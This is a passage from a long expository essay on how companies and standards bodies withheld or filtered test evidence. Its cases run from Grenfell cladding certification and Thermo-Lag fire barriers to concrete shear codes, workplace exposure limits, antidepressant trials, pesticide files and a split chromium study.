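In its reply, Kingspan accepts that there were "wholly unacceptable historical failings" in part of its UK insulation business, but says they did not cause the Grenfell Tower fire. The cladding was the main cause, but the Inquiry had also found in its first phase that the foam insulation on the tower contributed to how fast and how far the flames spread.

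Most of that foam was RS5000, made by Celotex, which also relied on a BS 8414 pass. The wall that passed in May 2014 contained fire-resisting magnesium oxide boards that the test report did not mention. A reader would therefore have credited the insulation and the listed cladding with a result that the boards had helped to produce. The full report on Kingspan's 2005 test described the masonry and the cement boards, so reading it would have revealed the test's limits. Reading the full Celotex report would not have helped a customer, because its description of the specimen was incomplete.

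Celotex says that its own review after the fire uncovered information that its management had not known, and that it disclosed the results promptly. It also says that the wall described in its marketing literature met the criteria when independent laboratories later tested it. If so, Celotex may have been selling a design that could have passed an honest test. But nobody had that evidence in 2014, and the wall at Grenfell was substantially different, with combustible cladding.

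### The bodies that accepted the evidence

The BBA could have seen that something was wrong with Arconic's certificate even without the hidden cassette result. The classification report on the riveted panels limited Class B to the riveted form, yet the BBA issued a certificate that covered both riveted and cassette panels. For the back of the panel, it accepted a test on a solid aluminium sheet with no plastic in it. It asked fire specialists for advice on this point, then told them it no longer needed their advice. Between the first assessment and the fire, nobody at the BBA had expertise in how materials react to fire.

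The BBA's reviews of the certificate were no better. The second review began in October 2013, and by January 2015 the BBA had written to Arconic at least twelve times to ask for new information. It then closed the review using brochures and other public material. It could have suspended the certificate, but at the time it did not suspend certificates when firms failed to reply.

The BBA's contract with Arconic already came close to the full disclosure that Morrell and Day wanted, since it covered any available test data and any new information about the product. But a duty to disclose is hard to enforce when the other party doesn't know that a test took place. The BBA could have asked the CSTB laboratory for test results when it contacted CSTB about factory inspections in May 2007, but it never did. CSTB might have refused, because it treated its reports as confidential to the customer, but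 the BBA would at least have known that there was something to ask Arconic about.

Kingspan supplied a sentence for the K15 certificate saying that "the product" met the criteria for the large-scale test, and the BBA inserted it word for word in October 2008. The Class 0 rating was based on tests of other products between 1991 and 2003. For buildings above 18 metres, the certificate referred readers to the certificate holder, Kingspan, for advice. The BBA proposed a correction two months later. Heath told his staff to "let the file gather dust", and the corrected certificate seems to have come out only in 2013.

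In May 2009 Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents council building inspectors, went further and certified that K15 could be considered a material of limited combustibility, although Kingspan had sent it no fire test data. Within days Heath gave instructions to stop fire-testing K15, and Kingspan relied on the certificate instead.

The Building Research Establishment (BRE), the laboratory that ran the large-scale tests, has a mixed record. It refused to write the general report that Kingspan wanted, and in 2006 it complained about a leaflet that described K15 as certified. But according to Meredith, after the failure of December 2007 BRE told him officially that no single component could be blamed, and unofficially that the foam had been fully involved in the fire and had kept burning when the flame went out. BRE's witnesses denied this, but the investigators believed Meredith,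 who had written it down at the time. A few days after the report, he had asked BRE to confirm that it would not put the unofficial view in writing. BRE also wrote the incomplete test report in Celotex's case.

### The government's unpublished test

The British government had known about the danger of such cladding since 2001, when aluminium panels with polyethylene cores burned violently in a large-scale test it had commissioned. The responsible department did not publish the result or tighten its guidance. Seven years later, Arconic began selling its panels in Britain with the BBA's certificate.

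In May 2000, another government study, commissioned to match the British ratings with the European ones, found only one product that achieved both Class 0 and Class E. Anyone who had seen the study and knew that Arconic's cassettes were Class E would have had good reason to doubt their Class 0 rating, but the study was not publicly available.

The government was not selling panels, so its silence is not a typical case of selective presentation, but it did have guidance to defend. Whatever the department's reasons, an architect looking for evidence against polyethylene cladding would have found neither document.

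### Thermo-Lag in American nuclear plants

A fire in a nuclear power plant can destroy the cables that operators need to shut the reactor down safely. Plants therefore have more than one set of essential equipment, and barriers around the cables are meant to limit fire damage to one set. From the early 1980s many American plants used Thermo-Lag, a barrier material that Thermal Science, a company in St. Louis, sold with ratings of one hour and three hours. At least 40 facilities had installed it by 1991.

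The test reports appeared to come from an independent firm, Industrial Testing Laboratories (ITL). In *Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalties*, William Travers (1999), a senior official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), stated that Thermal Science wrote the reports itself on ITL's stationery. ITL's representatives usually watched the test and checked the furnace temperatures, but they did not build the specimens. Thermal Science also copied signatures into some reports and told witnesses to backdate worksheets, so that the witnesses appeared to have watched work they had never seen.

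The NRC's case against Thermal Science included selective presentation as well as the fabrication of a report's author. Most of the specimens in the tests the company submitted were not built to its own installation manual, so they were poor evidence about barriers that were. In 1991 the NRC asked how much plants had to reduce the current in wrapped cables to stop them overheating. The company sent figures from 1986 and called them the most conservative it had, although it knew of a newer test that gave more conservative ones.

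Plants had been using these reports for years to meet the NRC's fire rules, and the agency had evidently not asked who ITL was. At a meeting in October 1991, an NRC official told Thermal Science's president, Rubin Feldman, that the agency was not familiar with ITL. Feldman replied that ITL's role was "as independent as you can make it". Inspectors who visited Thermal Science that December learned that the company had written the reports.

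The problems with the material itself had come to light at the River Bend plant in Louisiana. Staff there found damaged barriers during routine inspections in 1987, and later discovered that the installer had removed part of the wire mesh that holds the material together. The plant's owner could have blamed everything on bad installation, but it paid for a test of a barrier that its staff had built according to the manufacturer's instructions. The NRC's *Failure of Thermo-Lag Fire Barrier Material to Pass Fire Endurance Test* (1991) reports the results. The agency then commissioned its own tests at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, and reported them in *Current Fire Endurance Test Results for Thermo-Lag Fire Barrier Material* (1992).

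| Test | Rating | Time to exceed 163°C (325°F) | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable tray, October 1989 | 3 hours | 45 to 80 minutes, depending on the sensor | A power cable failed at 60 minutes and the tray collapsed at 82 |
| NIST panel, 15 July 1992 | 1 hour | About 22 minutes | The panel burned through at 46 minutes |
| NIST panel, 17 July 1992 | 3 hours | 2 hours 20 minutes | The average reached 206°C at 3 hours |

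In the one-hour test, a sensor on the side away from the fire reached 935°C, slightly hotter than the furnace, because the barrier itself was burning. The NIST tests exposed less than 60 centimetres of panel in each direction, and the flat panels lacked the joints and corners of real barriers. The bricks that held the three-hour panel's edges in place also kept the mesh from coming away, which may have improved the result. The 1989 test used a whole barrier around a tray 30 inches wide and gave a much worse result. River Bend's staff had already questioned whether results from smaller trays applied to one of that size.

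The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation in 1992. In 1995 a federal jury in Maryland acquitted Thermal Science and Feldman of all charges. The NRC then brought civil proceedings, and on 1 October 1996 it proposed penalties of $900,000 for nine violations, each involving false or incomplete statements to the agency. Thermal Science argued that the NRC had no authority over a company without a nuclear licence and that the case was a second prosecution for the same conduct. It also denied every violation, citing the acquittal. A district court refused to stop the proceedings, and on 3 May 1999 the NRC ordered the company to pay the full amount. At that point the company still had the right to a hearing, and an appeal was pending.

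The acquittal does not show that ITL wrote the reports, and the order does not settle whether Thermal Science meant to deceive. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a civil penalty does not. The NRC's staff did conclude that the violations were deliberate, but they worked for the agency that had brought the charges. The fire tests are the most certain part of the record because they don't depend on anyone's intent.

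The NRC's handling of another cable wrap, Hemyc, suggests that it had not fully learned from the Thermal Science case. In 2005, full-scale tests for the agency showed that Hemyc did not protect cables for the hour that plants were relying on. Thermal Science had kept information from the NRC, but the agency already had evidence of Hemyc's problems. Its Inspector General reported in 2008 that staff had had poor small-scale test results for Hemyc since the early 1990s and had been slow to act on them.

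### How far inquiry evidence goes

An inquiry with legal powers can establish whether a company knew about a result it left out, which someone with only the published record cannot do. Arconic's certificate would look much the same if its staff had forgotten the cassette test, but the emails show that they had not. The investigators also used the emails to check what witnesses said years later against what they had written at the time, which is largely why the investigators believed Meredith over BRE's staff.

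These powers do not apply abroad. Wehrle, whom the investigators considered by far the most important of Arconic's absent witnesses, lives in France and refused to give evidence. He and two colleagues relied on a French law that restricts the disclosure of commercial information to foreign proceedings, although the French government did not think the law applied. British police obtained many of the documents through European Investigation Orders. The investigators had to interpret some of Wehrle's emails without his account of them, and they declined to reach a firm conclusion where an innocent explanation remained possible, as with the test on the solid aluminium sheet. A British public inquiry also cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability.

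A larger gap is that these inquiries do not show how common such conduct is. The Grenfell investigators looked at these companies because a building had burned, and the NRC looked at Thermal Science because a plant had reported failures. A manufacturer that hides a bad result but whose products are not involved in a serious fire will not appear in either record, and neither will one that discloses everything. Estimating the rate of selective presentation from inquiries would repeat the Challenger managers' mistake of looking only at the flights with damage.

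Some evidence suggests that loose claims went beyond these companies. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry compared BBA certificates that used the same phrase, "may be regarded as" Class 0, for several other cladding products. Some of these products had passed the British tests, but for others the BBA had only a European Class B or results for a panel of a different colour. The investigators chose these certificates to work out what the phrase meant, so they cannot be used to estimate how common loose claims were.

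## Re-examined test records behind concrete codes and workplace exposure limits

The makers of cladding, insulation and cable barriers kept results from the bodies that judged their products. A standards body can also itself set a bad threshold if its record covers only some of the cases the threshold will govern. This can happen because nobody could run the missing tests, somebody filtered the results, or companies with a stake in the threshold supplied the evidence. Researchers have re-examined the records behind two influential American thresholds, the rule for shear in concrete beams and a list of limits for chemicals in workplace air.

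### The concrete shear formula

Concrete resists squeezing much better than pulling, so builders put steel bars along the side of a beam that stretches under load. Near the supports, the load also pulls the concrete apart along a slanting line. Steel loops called stirrups cross that line and hold the two sides together. Without them, a diagonal crack can run through the whole depth of the beam and break it with little warning.

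The American Concrete Institute (ACI) took its rule for this kind of failure from ACI-ASCE Committee 326's *Shear and Diagonal Tension* (1962). The committee collected the loads at which beams had cracked in various laboratories and fitted equations to them. The simplest one became a standard tool of American designers:

V = 2 × √f × b × d

V is the shear force in pounds that the concrete can resist, f is its compressive strength in pounds per square inch (psi), and b is the width of the beam in inches. The effective depth, d, is the distance in inches from the compressed face to the steel bars. By this formula, a beam ten times as deep can resist ten times the shear. The formula doesn't account for large beams being weaker for their size than small ones.

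The first serious warning came within five years. In *How Safe are Our Large Reinforced Concrete Beams?*, Kani (1967) of the University of Toronto compared four series of beams that were 6, 12, 24 and 48 inches deep. The largest beams had a safety factor about 40 percent lower than otherwise similar small ones. This decline in shear strength per unit of area as a beam gets deeper is called the size effect. Later experiments on large beams showed the same decline, including those in *Shear Strength of Large Reinforced Concrete Beams* by Shioya, Iguro and colleagues (1990). In *How Safe Are Our Large, Lightly Reinforced Concrete Beams, Slabs, and Footings?*, Collins and Kuchma (1999) warned that ACI's procedures could be very unsafe for large members with little steel.

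Some researchers doubted that size itself caused the weakness. *Shear Strength of Large Beams* (1972) reports only a small size effect in tests on 15 beams, from 150 to 1,000 mm deep, in which everything was scaled in proportion, including the stones in the concrete. Real deep beams contain stones and bars of ordinary size, so some of the weakness that Kani measured may come from changed proportions. A Purdue University dissertation, *Influence of member depth on the shear strength of concrete beams*, concludes that designers can hardly separate the effects of size and proportions in practice. It also reports strengths as low as half the ACI value, a loss that designers have to allow for whatever its cause.

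ACI put a size factor into its formula in the 2019 code, 52 years after Kani's paper. *Development of One-Way Shear Design Provisions of ACI 318-19 for Reinforced Concrete* gives the new rule. For ordinary concrete with no force along the beam's length, it is:

V = 8 × s × ∛ρ × √f × b × d, where s = √(2 ÷ (1 + d/10))

Here s is the size factor and ρ is the area of the lengthwise steel as a share of b × d. A beam without stirrups might be 12 inches wide, with an effective depth of 70 inches (about 1.8 m), 0.8 percent steel and concrete of 3,600 psi. The square root of 3,600 is 60, so the old formula gives 120 psi, or 100,800 pounds over the beam's 840 square inches. In the new formula, s is √(2/8), or 0.5, and the cube root of 0.008 is 0.2. The new formula therefore gives 8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 60 = 48 psi, or 40,320 pounds, so the old figure is two and a half times the new one.

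Depth accounts for a factor of two in that gap, and light reinforcement accounts for the rest. A beam only 10 inches deep with the same share of steel has a size factor of 1 and gets 96 psi. If that beam had about 1.6 percent steel, the two formulas would agree. So the 1962 formula was about right for small beams with plenty of steel but became dangerous when people applied it to large, lightly reinforced ones.

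Engineers were slow to learn this. *Shear Behaviour of Thick Slabs* (Collins, Quach and Bentz, 2020) describes a competition in which academics and practising engineers predicted the strength of a very large slab strip before it was tested. Half of the 66 entries overestimated the failure load by a factor of 1.5 to 5.5.

### How the later databases filtered their tests

By the end of the twentieth century, laboratories had run thousands of shear tests, but code writers usually worked from "a limited and somewhat arbitrary subset", according to Reineck, Kuchma and colleagues (2003) in *Shear Database for Reinforced Concrete Members without Shear Reinforcement*. They built a common database with written criteria for including tests. Each beam had to meet minimums for concrete strength, height and width, and pass a check to rule out failure in bending. When Reineck and colleagues compared the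 tests that met these criteria with the 1999 ACI code, they found that the code's rules became less safe as members got larger and more lightly reinforced.

ACI's shear committee and the German concrete committee DAfStb excluded a large share of the tests they collected for later versions of the database. In *Database of Shear Tests for Non-slender Reinforced Concrete Beams without Stirrups*, Reineck and Todisco (2014) kept 222 of 338 tests on beams with the load close to the support. In *The 2015 ACI-DAfStb Database of Shear Tests on Slender Prestressed Concrete Beams*, Dunkelberg et al. kept 214 of 574 tests on slender prestressed beams, in which tensioned steel compresses the concrete before the beam is loaded.

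These exclusions come close to the legitimate kind, because the groups published their criteria and applied them to strong and weak results alike. But even sensible criteria can bias the remaining data. A beam that fails in bending shows only that its shear strength was at least as high as the load it carried. Excluding such beams is reasonable because their actual shear strength is unknown, but it removes some that were strong in shear. Lightly reinforced beams may then look somewhat weaker than they are. This errs on the safe side, though a committee estimating average strength would still want to know about it.

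Zdeněk Bažant, an engineer at Northwestern University, objects instead to the distribution of sizes among the tests that remain. Most laboratory beams are small. Suppose that 90 small beams fail at 1.2 times the load a formula predicts and 10 large ones at 0.6 times. The average is 1.14, so the formula looks safe, although it overstates the strength of every large beam. A curve fitted to all 100 points will mostly describe the small ones. If the large beams also contain less steel, the fit won't show how much of their weakness comes from size. Bažant co-wrote *Comparison of Main Models for Size Effect on Shear Strength* (Yu, Le and colleagues, 2015), a report for ACI's shear committee that evaluates code formulas by the size effect they predict as well as by their match with the database.

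### Why the committees moved slowly

Tests on large beams were scarce for practical reasons. A beam scaled up seven times in every dimension weighs 343 times as much, and the laboratory has to cast it, lift it and find a machine strong enough to break it. A committee cannot fit a size effect without such tests. This explanation became weaker with each large beam tested after 1967. Bažant and Becq-Giraudon write in *Size Effect in Shear Failure of Reinforced Concrete Beams* that researchers who study fracture had generally accepted the size effect since the 1980s, while design engineers accepted it only as properly scaled tests of large beams appeared.

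Committee 326 had reviewed construction experience along with the tests. Beams that have stood for decades give an engineer some reason to doubt laboratory results that show them to be weak, but they are a poor test of this formula. American codes call for roughly twice the strength that the expected load requires, and few structures ever carry their full expected load. A beam with half its calculated strength could therefore stand for many years with almost nothing in reserve.

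The best argument against a size factor was based on another requirement in the code. By 2005, ACI required minimum stirrups in most beams deeper than 10 inches once the shear exceeded half of what the concrete could nominally resist. *ACI 318 Structural Concrete Building Code*, a paper on whether the code needed a size factor, argues that most of the database beams that failed below their calculated strength are therefore not evidence for one, since designers could not have relied on such beams in practice. This is a fair point about beams, but even with the requirement, the code allowed the beam in the example to go without stirrups up to 50,400 pounds, still a quarter more than the 2019 formula allows. The code also exempted slabs and footings, which are often the thickest members in a building.

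### Workplace limits and unpublished company evidence

A threshold limit value (TLV) is a concentration of a chemical in air that nearly all workers can supposedly breathe day after day without harm. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), which issues TLVs, is a voluntary body with no formal ties to the US government, despite its name. After Congress passed a workplace safety law in 1970, almost all of ACGIH's 1968 list became legally binding in the United States, and many other countries copied the values.

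ACGIH explains each limit in a reference work called the *Documentation*. Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, searched the 1986 edition for unpublished letters, reports and other messages from companies. They judged this material important for 89 substances, and it was the only basis for the limits on another 15. Together, these 104 substances made up more than a sixth of the list, which had fewer than 600. They concede that other experts would have chosen a slightly different set, because deciding what was "important" took judgement. The 15 limits with no other support depend much less on that judgement.

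Castleman and Ziem then tried to find the documents. They searched the surviving committee files and used replies to the New Jersey Department of Health, which had asked 17 companies for their evidence. Nine companies sent old documents or commented on their work. They found written copies of far less than half of the material, and the committee's former chairman, Herbert Stokinger, admitted that some of it had come by telephone.

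The committee could change a limit on little evidence, as it did for two lead compounds added to petrol. In January 1968 it announced that it was considering lowering their limits, partly to make the manufacturers produce data. On 1 April A. L. Linch reported that workers breathing more than the limit had lead in their urine "not significantly above a high normal". At a meeting over the next two days, the committee raised both limits, from 0.075 milligrams per cubic metre to 0.10 for one compound and 0.15 for the other. The *Documentation* never mentioned that Linch worked for DuPont. Six months earlier Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's leading medical expert, had written privately that he "would not take the risk of subjecting a group of men" to the existing limit. He wanted the committee to drop the numerical limits altogether.

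Stokinger had not been eager to rely on companies in this way, and in 1969 he called the chemical industry's contribution of data on new substances "pathetic". But before 1971 no federal agency regulated hazards in general industry, so firms held most of the evidence about what their workers breathed and how ill they became, and nobody could make them share it.

The committee tried to solve this problem by taking on company toxicologists and hygienists from 1970, and it often asked them to draft the case for limits on their own employers' products. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, counted more than 40 Dow Chemical products that the committee had assigned to one Dow toxicologist, Theodore Torkelson. Hervey Elkins, a long-serving member, complained when he left in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended limits far above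 the levels at which their own plants took action.

### Whether the cited studies supported the limits

Much of the committee's evidence was in published papers that anyone could check. In *But They Are Not Thresholds*, Roach and Rappaport (1990) looked up the studies of human experience that the *Documentation* cited and kept those with a measured exposure and a clear count of people affected. For the 1976 edition, the studies they kept covered 158 groups of people and 70 substances.

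In groups exposed at or below the 1976 limits, 17 percent of people were affected, and the figure for the 1986 edition was 14 percent. Hardly anyone in these groups should have been affected if the limits protected nearly all workers. The share varied widely between groups. Of the 43 groups at or below the 1976 limits, 11 had no affected members, while in 8 everyone was affected. One group of 1,182 people exposed to tetryl, an explosive, makes up more than 40 percent of the 1976 total, and only 50 of its members had symptoms. Without that group, the share affected rises from 17 to 27 percent.

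The committee had also overstated how well some of its sources supported its limits. Roach and Rappaport compared the 1976 text with the original papers for 28 substances and found that, for 21 of them, researchers had reported adverse effects below the limit. The committee had set the limit for chlorine dioxide at 0.1 parts per million (ppm) to prevent irritation and possible bronchitis, but the study it cited had found slight bronchitis in 7 of 12 workers who breathed less than that. Only five limits had clear support, and ACGIH had since lowered three of those. Some of the 21 conflicts are mild, though. For ethyl acetate, volunteers objected to a strong smell at half the limit, and the committee had warned that the limit might allow mild irritation.

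Roach and Rappaport argue that the committee set limits at levels industry had already achieved. In the 1976 data, the share of people affected had almost no correlation with how far their exposure was above or below the limit, but the limits were correlated with the exposures reported in the cited studies. In the 1986 data, exposures explained 61 percent of the variation in the limits. This second finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because factories usually control more toxic substances more tightly, so limits and exposures would move together even if the committee had considered only health. For 1986, Roach and Rappaport had also sought out studies with exposures at or below the limit, which itself produces some correlation. The direct contradictions in the cited papers are better evidence because they do not depend on a statistical pattern.

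### How the committee and its defenders replied

Stokinger answered that in more than 40 years there had been no serious health effects where employers kept exposures at or below the limits. Roach and Rappaport, who quote him, ask why, if so, the limit for vinyl chloride had fallen from 500 ppm to 5. The benzene evidence is also hard to reconcile with his claim. By 1986 Dow's epidemiologists had counted four deaths from one type of leukaemia among the company's benzene workers, when they would have expected 0.9. A government scientist put those workers' average exposure at 5.5 ppm, below ACGIH's limit of 10. The deaths do not refute Stokinger outright, because an average below the limit can include periods above it.

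A second defence is that the limits never promised to protect everyone. ACGIH said in its annual booklet that a "small percentage" of workers might feel discomfort at the limit and a smaller percentage might become ill. *Occupational Exposure Limits* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, calls this a practical restriction, because committees had long considered it infeasible to protect unusually sensitive people. This defence does not answer Roach and Rappaport well, because one worker in six is a lot for a "small percentage", and in several groups everybody was affected. It would answer a critic who had found only a few sensitive workers among many healthy ones.

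The toxicologist Dennis Paustenbach rejected the charge of industry control in a 1990 editorial, quoted in *ACGIH*, a post to an online discussion group (Hamilton, 1996). He argued that the early members had encouraged criticism, that more than 50 published papers described their methods, and that people would now regard them as zealots for workers' health. He may well be right about their motives, but published methods do not help a reader check what was said in a telephone call, and honest volunteers can still depend on what companies tell them.

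Paustenbach, Cowan and Sahmel (2011) say in a later handbook chapter, *The History and Biological Basis of Occupational Exposure Limits for Chemical Agents*, that there is little doubt the limits spared millions of people serious illness. They concede that the claim of safety is debatable for limits set before 1980 on chemicals later found to cause cancer. A limit can do much good and still be too high, since even a lax limit gives factories a target. Critics mainly objected that ACGIH described its limits as safe for nearly everyone. ACGIH now says in its *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* that the values are not fine lines between safe and dangerous conditions.

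### What re-analysis can prove

When a test record is unrepresentative because of limits on what people could test, the gap is often easy to find. Anyone with the published data can compare the sizes of the tested beams with the sizes that engineers build. But data from small beams are compatible with large beams being weaker, stronger or the same, and only new experiments like Kani's can show which is true. This kind of gap also isn't evidence about anyone's motives.

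A later researcher can restore results that were left out and see whether the conclusion changes, provided that somebody kept them and the reasons for excluding them. The reasons matter because a rule for excluding results can remove evidence on one side only. In 1976 the TLV committee published guidelines under which tumours in animals had no practical importance if the dose was above a certain maximum. There is a scientific case for this, since an enormous dose may cause tumours that a small one would not. But the rule could only remove evidence of danger, and Castleman and Ziem report that it kept two major industrial chemicals, trichloroethylene and dioxane, off the list of carcinogens. Re-analysis can show that a rule had this effect, but meeting minutes, letters or testimony are needed to show that somebody chose it for that reason.

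Evidence from interested companies is the hardest to re-examine, because the company decides whether to keep the original and who may read it. When Castleman and Ziem obtained a report, they could compare it with the published summary. The *Documentation* reported that an iron compound caused no deaths in a DuPont study of six rats. According to the full report, all six rats had shrunken testicles, and it is unclear whether DuPont ever told the committee. For zinc stearate, the *Documentation* cited many years of experience in the rubber industry without adverse effects, but B.F. Goodrich, the source, told New Jersey that nobody had ever made an organised study of the workers.

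If no document exists, a researcher can show that nobody can check the limit, but not that the limit is wrong. Some of the 104 limits may be adequate. Researchers also can't learn from a surviving report about studies that a company chose not to send. Dow's finding of chromosome damage in benzene workers became public only because the scientist responsible resigned in 1978 to publish it.

Re-analysis of this kind also requires cited sources. Castleman and Ziem could count the 104 substances because the 1986 *Documentation* named its unpublished sources. In the edition that began to appear in 1991, ACGIH removed those citations and referred only to published literature. According to Castleman and Ziem's 1994 paper, ACGIH did this without reviewing the limits, and for 85 percent of the substances with revised entries that year, nobody had scrutinised the limit in the previous five years. Published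 research may independently support some of the limits, but a reader with only the new edition can no longer tell which ones began with a company's letter or telephone call.

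## Finding missing results by comparing records and by statistics

When a published record omits a result, someone else may still hold a fuller record that includes it. A researcher with access to both can compare them and count the missing results. Without the fuller record, the researcher has to look for patterns that selection tends to leave in published results, which usually requires many results.

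The best comparisons come from drugs and chemicals, because in those fields an authority held a more complete record. The US drug regulator has records of failed trials that medical journals never published. The US pesticide regulator received studies that were missing from the files submitted in Europe, and a bankruptcy court's papers led to an unpublished study of chromium workers. Outsiders had no second record to compare for Arconic's cladding, because the French laboratory kept its full reports confidential.

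### Antidepressant trials

A drug company that wants to use a trial to win approval must register it with the FDA and state in advance which outcome will decide whether the drug worked. The company later submits the results and the raw data, which the agency's statisticians re-analyse. The FDA therefore knows about failed trials, and a company cannot switch to a more favourable outcome without the agency noticing.

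In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used FDA reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. They looked for a journal article on each trial and, if they found none, asked the company, as a last resort by certified letter. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) used a similar method for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013, in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. The table counts a trial as positive if the FDA judged that the drug had beaten a placebo on the outcome chosen in advance. The effect size is the difference between drug and placebo, measured in standard deviations.

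| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's record | 74 | 30 |
| Positive trials | 38 | 15 |
| … that journals reported as positive | 37 | 15 |
| Other trials | 36 | 15 |
| … that journals reported as not positive | 3 | 7 |
| … that journals reported as positive | 11 | 2 |
| … that no journal published | 22 | 6 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Effect size in the FDA's record | 0.31 | 0.24 |

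Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials of the older drugs had succeeded, when only 51 percent had. The drugs still did better than placebo in the complete record, so selective reporting exaggerated a real effect by about a third. It misled doctors and patients, but not the FDA, which had the results of the failed trials when it approved the drugs.

Turner and his co-authors could not tell whether companies had held back the missing trials or journals had turned them down. Journals are harder to blame for the 11 trials that appeared as successes, because whoever wrote those articles chose which result to present first. Nine of the articles left out the planned outcome, and a reader without the FDA's copy of the plan would not have known it was missing.

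Reporting improved for the newer drugs, after journals and Congress had begun to require public registration of trials. The share of unsuccessful trials that journals reported accurately rose from 11 to 47 percent. For the older drugs, the 2022 paper counts 4 accurately reported trials out of 37, while the 2008 paper counted 3 out of 36. The authors think the new rules played a major role but allow that lawsuits and bad publicity might have been enough to cause the improvement. The sample is also small, and five of the eight badly reported trials were of one drug, vilazodone, so a single company's publication policy could account for most of them.

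Journals published two trials of vilazodone, both successful, while the FDA's records show seven trials, of which two succeeded. The maker has a partial defence, because both successful trials used a 40 mg dose and the failed ones mostly tested lower doses or wide dose ranges. When Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the exaggeration for the four newer drugs fell to about zero. But the FDA approves doses that did well in trials, so this restriction favours successful results. Doctors could not weigh the argument about doses because the five failed trials had not been published.

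### Pesticide studies missing from European files

A company seeking European Union approval for a pesticide must submit a file of safety studies, most of which it has paid for itself. For three decades, the rules have required it to include every study it has carried out or justify any omission. Mie and Rudén (2022), in *What you don’t know can still hurt you*, reported that the file for the weedkiller glyphosate lacked a 2001 study sponsored by one of the applicant companies. In that study, a glyphosate salt affected the activity of young rats.

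Mie and Rudén (2023), in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, looked at tests in which laboratories dose pregnant and nursing rats and examine the brains and behaviour of the young. They found 35 such studies that companies had given to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and for which they could read the matching European file. Nine of the 35 were missing from the latest European file, and Mie and Rudén could find no justification for leaving them out.

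Three of the nine had an effect on European decisions once regulators obtained them. For the insecticide abamectin, regulators lowered the doses they considered safe, so some uses, such as on apples, face limits or an end to authorisation. Four more might affect a safe dose or a hazard classification. One made no difference, and too little was known about the last to judge its effect.

These figures measure how incomplete the files were. They are weaker evidence that companies selected studies by result, because Mie and Rudén did not compare the findings of the nine missing studies with those of the 26 that companies had included. They also could not always tell who was responsible for an omission. Syngenta had sponsored the abamectin study, but five other companies submitted the 2016 file and may not have known about it. The true share of missing studies could be higher than 26 percent,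 because the method cannot find a study that a company withheld from both authorities.

Bayer's *Public Statement on Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies* covers three of the nine studies. The company says that it always followed the rules, that two of the studies were finished only after it had applied in Europe, and that none of the three contained anything that could have changed the assessment. The European review supports the last claim for fenamiphos but not for another insecticide, ethoprophos, whose study contributed to the EU's refusal to renew approval in 2019. Bayer's better defence on ethoprophos is that it had sold the product in 2010 and passed on all its studies, and that the new owner, AMVAC, prepared the file that lacked this one.

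Chemistry World's *Finding the line between commercially sensitive information and public and environmental protection* reports that manufacturers also argue the data were not required. Companies did not have to run this kind of study for every pesticide, but they had to report any they did run. The European Commission has said it considers the omissions by Bayer and Syngenta a breach. Since March 2021, companies have had to notify the EU's food safety authority of new studies by the time the studies start, but this rule does not apply to older studies.

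### The divided chromium study

Hexavalent chromium, which factories use for plating and pigments, causes lung cancer. The American workplace limit of 52 micrograms per cubic metre of air came from a 1943 recommendation meant only to prevent holes in workers' nasal passages. In 2003 a court ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to issue a new limit. The agency proposed 1 microgram in October 2004 and asked for evidence on workers with low exposures, especially those at a plant in Castle Hayne, North Carolina.

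*Selected science* (Michaels, Monforton and Lurie, 2006) reports that the chromium industry already had results from a study it had commissioned of workers at Castle Hayne, one other American plant and two German ones. The consultants' plan called combining data from the plants crucial because earlier studies had been too small to settle the question. Their final report, dated September 2002, grouped workers by average exposure. The middle group, exposed to 1.2 to 5.8 micrograms, had nearly five times the lowest group's odds of dying from lung cancer. The margin of error was wide (1.5 to 16 times), but the middle group's exposures started barely above the limit that OSHA was proposing.

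OSHA had not received this report when it stopped taking evidence in April 2005. Weeks earlier, the consultants had published an article on the two American plants alone, with three lung cancer deaths and no sign of increased risk. OSHA received their paper on the German plants that October. They had merged the low and middle groups in that paper, so the increase in the middle group no longer showed.

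Dividing a study can remove a finding even if every death is reported. Suppose that 20 workers die of a disease when 12 deaths were expected. An excess that large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time, which most researchers would take seriously. If the workers came from two plants, each with 10 deaths against 6 expected, an excess that large at a single plant would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. Two separate papers could each report no significant increase.

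Michaels and his co-authors found the full report through an internet search. The foundation that had managed the study for the industry had gone bankrupt, and court documents led them to people who had copies. They sent the report to OSHA in June 2005. Lurie, one of the co-authors, worked for Public Citizen, a campaign group that had sued for a stricter limit, so the paper comes from one side of the dispute. But it gives the figures from both versions and shows that the excess of lung cancer across all four plants was less certain than the trend with exposure. Lung cancer deaths were 66 percent above the expected number using one set of comparison rates and 37 percent above it using another, and chance could explain the smaller excess.

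The industry's lawyer, Kate McMahon, called the charge of manipulation "completely unfounded and wrong". According to Insurance Journal (2006), she said that the industry had told OSHA about the planned four-plant study in 1998, that the study was overlooked after the bankruptcy, and that the German part was held back because no journal had yet published it. The consultants said the study was split because the American plants had measured chromium in air and the German plants in urine. But Public Citizen pointed out that the consultants' own report had combined the two measurements using a conversion factor.

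The claim that the study was overlooked is hard to accept in full. In April 2005 a plastics trade association told OSHA that the German plants showed excess deaths only in the most exposed group, so someone in the industry knew about unpublished results and passed on a favourable summary without the data. McMahon's claim about the consequences is better supported. *Shiny Science* (Frazer, 2006) reports her saying that OSHA had considered the full study, which Public Citizen had supplied, and that it had not changed the agency's view of the risk. In February 2006 OSHA set the limit at 5 micrograms, which it described as the greatest reduction in risk that was technically and economically feasible.

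### Patterns in published results

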